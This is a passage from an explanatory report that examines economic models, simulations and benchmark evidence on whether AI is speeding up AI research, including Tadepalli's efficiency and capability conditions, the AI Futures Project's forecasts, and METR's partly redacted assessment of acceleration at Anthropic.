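| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 5.4 | 1.00 | 0.186 | 0.47 |
| 10-fold | 4.5-fold | 3.7 | 2.10 | 0.130 | 0.67 |
| 10-fold | none | 6.1 | 2.10 | 0.078 | 1.10 |

In the last three rows, v comes from the 14-point annual rise instead of the slope across models. The last row is relevant because, as Ho noted, capability has recently risen with little growth in training compute. If training compute did not grow at all, the threshold is 0.078 whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold, because faster algorithmic progress raises r and lowers v by the same factor. The result then depends less on how fast algorithms improve than on how much of the rise in capability came from larger training runs.

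In these rows, part of the 14 points comes from reasoning models using more compute to answer each question rather than from better training. Removing that part would lower v and raise the threshold.

In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that tenfold progress would raise estimates of r several-fold and make a software intelligence explosion seem much more likely. But if much of the measured progress came from using a few old inventions at larger scale, researchers contributed less to it than those estimates assume. Ho gave this second point more weight and ended up thinking an explosion less likely than before examining the evidence.

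Faster growth in inference compute would raise the threshold. If research effort grew by 1.5 log points a year as a result, while algorithmic efficiency still tripled annually, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth would be 0.73 and the threshold 0.21. But a surge in effort takes research off the balanced growth path, and the ratio then falls until algorithmic progress catches up, even if the true return to research has not changed.

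### Separating capability from efficiency

A model with a single index of research effort implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and so would enough copies of a weak AI system.

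Tadepalli considers this implausible and instead divides AI research into tasks. People can do all of the tasks, and capability is the share that AI can also do. Efficiency is AI's output on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The number of researchers and the stock of chips for running AI stay fixed.

These definitions differ from everyday usage. If a new AI system writes better code for the same computing cost, efficiency rises, because the economic model treats higher quality within a task as equivalent to lower cost. Capability rises only when AI takes on a task it could not do before.

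The tasks are complements, so plenty of output on one cannot fully make up for too little on another. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the AI labour that the chips supply (measured in researcher-equivalents), and α the share of tasks that AI can do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, the most research the laboratory can produce is

R = 1 / [α²/X + (1 − α)²/L]

If AI can do so many tasks that it has very little labour for each, people work on those tasks too, and R = L + X. The table applies these formulas to a laboratory with 100 researchers.

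| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 100 | AI labour of 1,000 | AI labour of 10,000 | Ceiling with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 364 | 396 | 400 |
| 90% | 200 | 1,099 | 5,525 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 200 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it 100 times as efficient raises research output from 200 to 396, slightly less than double. Researchers must still do the other half themselves, and those tasks limit total output. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

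Higher capability on its own doesn't raise output either. With AI labour of 100, raising the automated share from 50% to 99% leaves output at 200, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. When both improve, output rises from 200 to 10,100.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two conditions:

- **Efficiency:** Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double efficiency, and with it the supply of AI labour. The number of doublings is the efficiency return, r_E.
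- **Capability:** Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the ceiling in the table's last column. The number of doublings is the capability return, r_C.

The smaller return determines whether growth eventually speeds up or slows down. Neither condition requires full automation. In this model, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the outcome depends on how fast it shrinks.

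On a balanced growth path, both returns are ratios of growth rates:

r_E = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

r_C = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / [(1 − σ) × (growth rate of research effort)]

The factor 1 − σ appears because the ceiling is L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)). With a σ of 0.5, halving the human-only share, 1 − α, quadruples the ceiling.

### Estimating the automated share from task lengths

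Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic's catalogue of its own work has 378 categories, but only the overall shares are public. Tadepalli therefore estimates capability growth from METR's time horizon.

This requires assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. It also requires assuming that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, which also describes large incomes and city sizes. In such a distribution, each time the length doubles, the share of work in longer tasks falls by the same factor, 2^k. The index k describes how quickly long tasks become rare.

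Tadepalli's central value for k is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. For example, if 50% of all working hours went on tasks longer than four hours, 20% would go on tasks longer than eight hours and 8% on tasks longer than 16.

The estimate of k comes from 96 tasks that METR gave to skilled people. Its central value depends on the tasks that took longer than four hours, of which there were only 15, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, k is 0.52, and each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Real tasks from METR's first trial with software developers give 1.87, but METR had asked those developers to choose tasks of two hours or less. METR's tasks also have a clearer scope than most research and can be scored automatically, so they may include fewer or more long tasks than the work of a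 real laboratory.

The all-or-nothing assumption matters less than it may seem to, because the calculation uses only the growth rate of the time horizon. A model fails about half of the tasks as long as its time horizon, so a laboratory might not call such tasks automated, but the horizon for an 80% success rate has doubled just as quickly.

Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, or grown by 1.93 log points a year. Part of this growth came from larger training runs, which the model holds fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. The human-only share therefore shrinks by 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 log points a year.

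Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. The baseline of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, and such models take their values from studies of labour and capital in the wider economy. Research effort grows by 0.86 log points a year, which is the growth of laboratory staff. The two returns are

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

r_C = 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) = about 3.45

Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the ceiling on research output about 11-fold. Actual output rises much less, because AI labour is limited. Capability is well above its threshold, while efficiency is only just above it.

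The efficiency result depends on how Tadepalli weights four estimates of algorithmic progress. He gives half the weight to the fall in the price of running models, 1.17 log points a year, and splits the other half equally among three estimates of training efficiency: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision and 0.09 for language-model innovations that help equally at every scale. With equal weights, the average would be 0.79 and r_E would be 0.92, below the threshold.

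Gundlach and colleagues derived their main estimate from the prices of open-weight models on a test of graduate-level science questions between April 2024 and November 2025. They did not have enough data on open-weight models to do the same for software engineering, which is closer to AI research. The speed also depends on the difficulty of the work. Across all models, including closed ones, the price of reaching the highest range of scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Those figures also reflect cheaper hardware and stronger competition, but the gap suggests that efficiency should not be treated as a single number.

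### What the simulation measures

To see how uncertain the result is, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times and checked both conditions each time. For each input, the last column of the table shows the average share of the uncertainty about the outcome that learning its exact value would remove.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency (log points a year) | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
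| Growth of research staff (log points a year) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon (log points a year) | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 95% intervals for both returns include one, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

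The 49% figure is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable choices would give a different share. For example, with equal weights on the four estimates of algorithmic progress, the efficiency condition alone would hold in roughly 42% of draws instead of 56%. Every draw also assumes that the model is correct, and the model leaves out the possibility of a shortage of experiment compute.

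Tadepalli considers it a more robust result that efficiency is the likelier obstacle. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none meets both conditions, while among the fastest fifth 85% do. Learning the exact rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. (The remainder depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs.)

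The percentages for k and σ are small because the capability return, r_C, is so far above one that a single unfavourable value rarely brings it below one. They are not evidence that either parameter has been measured well. Lowering only k, to 0.52, gives an r_C of 1.38, and lowering only σ, to zero, gives 1.35. Lowering both gives 0.54, and the condition fails.

### Why the two results differ

The two calibrations describe different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI speeds up research enough today, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe eventual growth, once AI labour is plentiful. In Tadepalli's model, if AI supplies a tenth as much labour as people do, a 1% gain in efficiency can raise research output by at most about 0.09%. The feedback could therefore be too weak today even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

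The two calibrations also leave out different things. Tadepalli omits training compute and experiment compute, which may be the largest potential bottleneck. These omissions may make an acceleration look more likely than it is. On the other hand, Tadepalli's model would treat an AI system that chose experiments better than any human only as more efficient at that task, and past price trends could not reveal such a gain. Tadepalli notes that other forecasts give superhuman research judgement a large role. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, such judgement would increase u, though it is unclear whether anyone could measure it.

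Cunningham and colleagues' calibration leaves out the falling cost of running models, which Tadepalli's efficiency condition depends on. They model this second loop only in their appendix, and think it is currently weak because METR's agents soon stopped making much progress on the NanoGPT speedrun.

Neither calibration includes limits on coordination. Phil Trammell, who co-wrote the September paper, argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If they did this badly, extra AI labour would add less than either calibration assumes.

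Both papers also combine figures from different periods. In the September calibration, algorithmic progress is an average for 2012 to 2023, staff growth covers 2022 to 2025, and the uplift figure ends in 2026. If research effort grew half as fast during the earlier period as the calibration assumes, r would be 2, and the threshold for u would fall to 0.077. Tadepalli divides the rate of efficiency growth by the growth of staff since late 2022, but the efficiency figure comes partly from 2024 and 2025 and partly from the decade before.

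Both papers calibrate their models rather than fit them to data, and neither checks whether its model reproduces the year-by-year growth of AI capability. Each calibration uses a ratio of two average growth rates, which leaves no data for such a test. Both papers also assume that past growth was steady when they calculate the return to research, so the calculation cannot detect an acceleration that had already begun.

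Anthropic's figures on its own research allow a rough check of Tadepalli's numbers. Claude led under 1% of that work in February 2026 and 26% in August, so the share it did not lead fell from about 99% to 74%, or by roughly 0.6 log points a year. Tadepalli's values for k and the growth of the time horizon imply a decline of 1.31 × 1.93 = 2.5 log points a year, including the effect of larger training runs. If the slower rate were right and 46% of it came from software, the capability return would be about 0.8, and capability rather than efficiency would be the main obstacle.

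The comparison is loose because Claude can "lead" a task while people supervise it, and because a laboratory may take months to hand over work that a new model can already do. The Pareto pattern also applies only to long tasks, so the automated share may grow at a different rate while AI is still taking over short ones.

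## Simulation models and where their parameters come from

A condition such as r × u × v > 1 indicates whether progress would accelerate, but not when or how fast. Simulations estimate the timing and speed by applying similar equations repeatedly, one short period at a time. They can account for a growing stock of chips, shifts of compute from one use to another, and improvements becoming harder to find. But they need many more parameters than a single condition does, and modellers have had to guess many of them.

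### What happens in one step

*Pseudocode for the model* outlines an early simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Ten research teams draw on a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has a gain in algorithmic efficiency and a time for designing, programming, running and analysing it. The program then repeats four steps:

1. A team analyses a finished experiment, and algorithmic efficiency rises by that experiment's gain.
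2. The program adds the growth in physical compute to get the new level of effective compute.
3. It looks up how much AI at that level speeds up design, programming and analysis.
4. A team with fewer than three experiments running chooses another and starts work on it.

The choice in the last step depends on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. A team with a taste of 1 picks an experiment at random. A team with a taste of 4 picks four at random and runs the one with the largest gain for the time it takes. On average, that experiment ranks better than 80% of the pool.

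The modellers wrote the schedule of speed-ups by hand. They set other constants so that a typical run without automation looked roughly realistic. Any acceleration in the output therefore depends on speed-ups that nobody had measured.

### Davidson's model and GATE

Much of this work starts from Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model splits software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. The share of automated tasks, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers together determine the research input. This input improves software, with diminishing returns, and better software raises effective compute for the next step.

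The dates depend heavily on two quantities that nobody has observed. One is the training compute needed for AI that can do every task, which Davidson estimated from comparisons with the human brain. The other is how much less compute would be needed to automate 20% of tasks.

Other inputs, such as the growth rates of compute and algorithms, are easier to check. With Davidson's original settings, the model put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This comparison checks the growth rates but doesn't test the equations that connect them.

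Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) places a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute automates more tasks and supplies more AI labour for each automated task. Output then rises, and part of it pays for further investment. An imaginary planner decides how much to consume and invest, and how to divide compute between training larger models and running more copies of existing ones. In the standard version, this planner knows the future and can invest in automation long before it pays off. Because real investors don't know the future, Epoch AI also offers an optional version with uncertainty.

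GATE takes its elasticity of substitution between tasks from other industries and its compute requirement for full automation from the same brain-based approach as Davidson's. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034. Epoch AI's *epoch impact report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as further work, so that date is an untested prediction.

### From AI 2027 to a model of research taste

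The AI Futures Project published its first widely read forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, in April 2025. To forecast how fast AI would improve after it could do all coding, the forecasters listed a series of milestones. They used their judgment to estimate how long human researchers alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed up the work. They then derived the return to research, r, from one of those estimated times. They got 1.56 in one part of the forecast and 2.77 in another, whereas most central estimates from past AI research lie between 1 and 2.

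The group replaced this in December 2025 with a simulation of the research process. Human and AI coders prepare experiments, and their labour and the available compute determine how many a laboratory can run. Research taste determines how much the laboratory gains from each one. The results improve software, which makes AI better at coding and choosing experiments. Once coding labour is plentiful, experiment compute becomes the bottleneck, and better taste is the main way to speed up research with the same chips.

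The main parameters come from very different kinds of evidence:

| Parameter | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of the time horizon | Measured trend | METR's tests |
| Value of a top researcher's chosen experiments relative to a median researcher's | 3.7, later about 4 | Survey of AI researchers |
| Rate at which AI's research taste improves (model's units) | 2.1 to 3, depending on the forecaster | Speed at which AI passed through the human range in other fields |
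| Time horizon needed to automate coding | 3 years, later 1 year | Judgement |
| Coding uplift in August 2026 | 2 | Judgement, based on surveys, a trial and a private estimate |

The second parameter has a large effect once AI surpasses people. The model defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that human's lead over the median, which puts it three times as far above the median as the best human. Because the model assumes that the value of chosen experiments rises exponentially with this distance, a factor of 3.7 for the best human becomes 3.7³, or about 51, for the AI. A survey estimate of 3 would have produced 27, and an estimate of 4 would have produced 64. The assumption can't be checked at that level because no such researchers exist.

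How fast AI's taste improves is the largest source of uncertainty about the speed of progress after full automation. With median values, better taste alone would not sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

### How far the guesses move the dates

Replacing the *AI 2027* model with its successor moved one central estimate for full coding automation from January 2027 to December 2031. Changes to the model's structure contributed more to this shift than new data did. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year to new parameter estimates, one to slower projected growth in compute and staff, one to adding experiment compute to the model, and two to a smaller modeled effect of automation. That effect shrank partly because the old model had mistakenly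 left out diminishing returns to software research.

The choice of curve can matter just as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. If every doubling took the same amount, Kokotajlo's date for automated coding would move from 2029 to 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. The reasons included new data, a shorter assumed doubling time and a lower required time horizon.

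Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to forecast when coding will be automated, which extrapolate coding uplift and company revenue. They also published a simple version of the uplift method, which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo sets the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table applies the same formula to other values that the forecasters mention.

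| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Months from August 2026 | Date of automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4, as in Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 2 months, the raw trend in Anthropic's surveys | 8 | April 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |

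Kokotajlo took some confidence from uplift, revenue and time horizons all giving similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing values for the full one.

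The August version also simulates the time it takes to train new models, which makes very fast progress less likely. But preliminary tests by P-Zero Research led Lifland to assume that research taste improves faster.

### Checks against later events

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, the group put the pace at 70% to 90% of what was predicted. But uplift in AI research, the measure closest to the feedback loop, was much further behind than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point.

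The revised model then seems to have erred in the other direction, underestimating how much AI would speed up progress. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% probability of a speed-up that large by November.

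METR's estimate is uncertain, so it is unclear how badly the model failed. METR would not be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. AI may also have caused less of the change. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger suggested that Anthropic was getting a boost from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had got a year earlier.

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping the model and discarding every simulated run that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the median remaining run, an AI system that makes all human AI researchers obsolete arrives in February 2027. The date is later if runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations from recent evidence give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

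Filtering adjusts all the parameters together, so it is closer to estimation than anything else these modellers have done. But one or two estimated speed-ups cannot identify so many parameters. A run may match because AI adds a great deal of labour, because experiment compute is only a mild bottleneck, or because ideas are easy to find, and runs that match for different reasons could diverge later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the new evidence strong that AI adds a great deal of labour, but much weaker that compute is only a mild bottleneck, since a compute bottleneck may appear only after further automation.

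Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings concern only AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that faster AI research does not supply. The AI Futures Project itself says that the way its model translates research ability into general ability is very rough.

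*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of task length with data from inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths forecast in *AI 2027* are 111 times those OpenAI reports for its own work and 114 times Google's. The comparison is imperfect because company figures depend on which tasks people delegate, but a gap this large casts doubt on any guess about which benchmark time horizon would be enough to automate a laboratory's coding.

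### Why publish a precise date?

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It argues that a model makes those guesses explicit, so readers can see which ones matter and change them on the project's website. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland adds that a detailed scenario is useful as a specific hypothesis even if that exact scenario is unlikely.

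Publishing the model is useful because an error such as the missing diminishing returns is easier to find in written equations than in someone's intuition. The case for publishing the headline dates is weaker, because people can repeat the dates without the parameters behind them. The dates also don't always come directly from the model. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

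### A model with delayed feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a simulation to compare mechanisms rather than to forecast dates. In this model, better AI raises research productivity only after a delay τ (tau), the time it takes for an improvement to reach a new model and for researchers to benefit from it. Small gains in capability grow from one development cycle to the next if

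χa/σ > 1

The parameter a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, integration and training. The hardening rate σ (sigma) is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If a is 0.8 and both χ and σ are 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 and the gains fade. If the laboratory gets better at checking and using AI-generated research, so that χ rises to 0.75, the ratio rises to 1.2 and crosses the threshold without a more capable model.

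The delay limits how fast gains amplify but does not affect the threshold. With a ratio of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, no matter how many people and chips the laboratory adds.

Burtsev sets the baseline pace so that AGI arrives in 2050 without feedback, in line with expert surveys, and chooses a delay of six months as plausible. No direct estimates exist for the other main parameters. Changing only a has an enormous effect:

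| Gain, a | Highest value of χa/σ | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The model connects these parameters to things a laboratory could record. Burtsev defines research capability by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks falls, with quality and prices held constant. A laboratory could also record how long each development cycle takes and how much of the benefit from AI-generated research reaches the next model. Estimating a and σ would be harder because the laboratory would have to separate the effect of better AI from that of extra staff and compute over several generations of models.

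The speed of progress cannot replace these measurements, because in Burtsev's model adding chips or researchers can produce rapid progress even while the ratio stays below one.

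## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, new models should improve faster than older ones did. Researchers can also look for such a speedup in the record of test scores, then investigate its cause. The record shows two speedups. The first came in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it. The second came at Anthropic in late 2025, and METR suspects that AI is the main reason it has lasted.

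### Testing for a change of pace

Suppose the best score on an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and by 15 in the third. A line with a bend will fit these scores better than a straight one even if the third year was a fluke, because it has more parameters. A better test is to fit both lines to the early scores and see which predicts the later ones more accurately, then add the next score to the fit and repeat.

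Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The main criterion was each curve's error in predicting the next six months. On three measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upwards also predicted well, so the test supports an acceleration but does not determine the growth rate.

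The fourth measure, an index based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark tests how well models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. Still, writing machine-learning code is closer to AI research than solving competition mathematics. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and laboratories can train models directly on the problems.

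In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI to April 2024 and estimates that the best score then began to grow 90% faster. The time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so the dates match only roughly. Few models set a new record in these years, and the early scores are imprecise:

| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Interval |
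|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1 to 116.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7 to 129.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

The record rose by 7.9 points a year from GLaM to GPT-4 Turbo and by 16.6 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro, so the pace roughly doubled. But if the earlier period starts with GPT-3.5, only three months after GLaM, the earlier pace was 4.2 points a year and progress became about four times as fast. A trend fitted to every record depends less on the starting point, but it relies on the same uncertain early scores.

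### Equal steps on different scales

Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the units. If the time horizon doubles every six months, from one hour to two, four and eight, its growth accelerates when measured in hours but is steady in doublings. METR counts doublings, so progress accelerates on its scale only if the doubling time shortens.

Nobody knows whether going from 16 hours to 32 takes as much research as going from one hour to two. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the later doublings to be easier, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may be able to do so over several months. One reader objected that junior programmers who can finish a task lasting several weeks can't necessarily run a project lasting years. If the later doublings are easier, the doubling time would shrink even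 if research continued at the same pace.

The ECI has a similar problem. Its statistical model treats one point as a fixed change in the odds of success on a given test, which need not correspond to a fixed amount of research. The different results for 2024 suggest that at least one of the scales is uneven. If a doubling of the time horizon were always worth five ECI points, as it roughly was when Epoch AI launched the index, both measures would have sped up by the same percentage. An increase of 90% in one and 40% in the other implies that each doubling came to be worth about 36% more points. (The two estimates also cover somewhat different models and periods, which could explain part of the gap.)

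### Longer tasks are harder to measure

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Tadepalli used the trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The two growth rates were measured on different sets of tasks, so some or all of the difference between them may come from the change in tasks rather than a further acceleration. METR had to change the tasks because the earlier ones were becoming too easy for models. The longest task in the earlier set took people about 30 hours, so that set could not have confirmed the horizon of around 40 hours that Todd extrapolated for Claude Mythos Preview.

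Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer. If its estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, the newest models' time horizons would appear to have doubled one extra time, equal to 3.6 months of progress.

METR also added tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. AI research needs skill at both these and checkable tasks, but a time horizon based on checkable tasks doesn't measure how fast models are improving on the others.

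### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the cause of any acceleration comes from METR's examination of research inside Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

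METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Basis of the estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
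| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of the index's benchmarks.

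*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. But METR had Anthropic's figures on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Larger training runs raise scores every year, but if compute grows at a constant rate, they add about the same number of points each year, so they cannot explain a faster rise.

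Better algorithms would then have to explain all of the increase. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If two-thirds of the earlier gain came from algorithms, they contributed 10 points a year and compute contributed 5. If compute still contributes 5, algorithms now contribute 24, or 2.4 times as much as before.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled, that share means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast if the contributions are multiplied, or 1.8 times if they are added. METR thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and it cited no decisive evidence on the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic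 Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

Cotra calculates that for algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast, AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers four to nine times as fast, assuming labour and experiment compute matter equally. Because improvements have become harder to find after months of rapid progress, Cotra puts the requirement today at around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is consistent with METR's guess if they judge their own productivity accurately. In spring, Todd cited an estimate of a 1.6-fold productivity gain from Mythos Preview and calculated that this would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. If METR's guess is right, either the productivity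 gain grew very quickly over the summer or the spring estimate was far too low.

AI does not yet seem to do the most important research on its own. METR found that AI systems could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the central parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material might not settle the question anyway. METR says much of it had several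 plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organizations very uncertain.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up of less than twofold, and that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section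 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low.

### A jump, a catch-up or a new trend

Sceptics have questioned whether Anthropic's progress follows a new trend and whether AI caused the change. Much of the dispute about the trend concerns Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026 and scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. Todd estimated that it represented about six months of progress on the company's index in two months.

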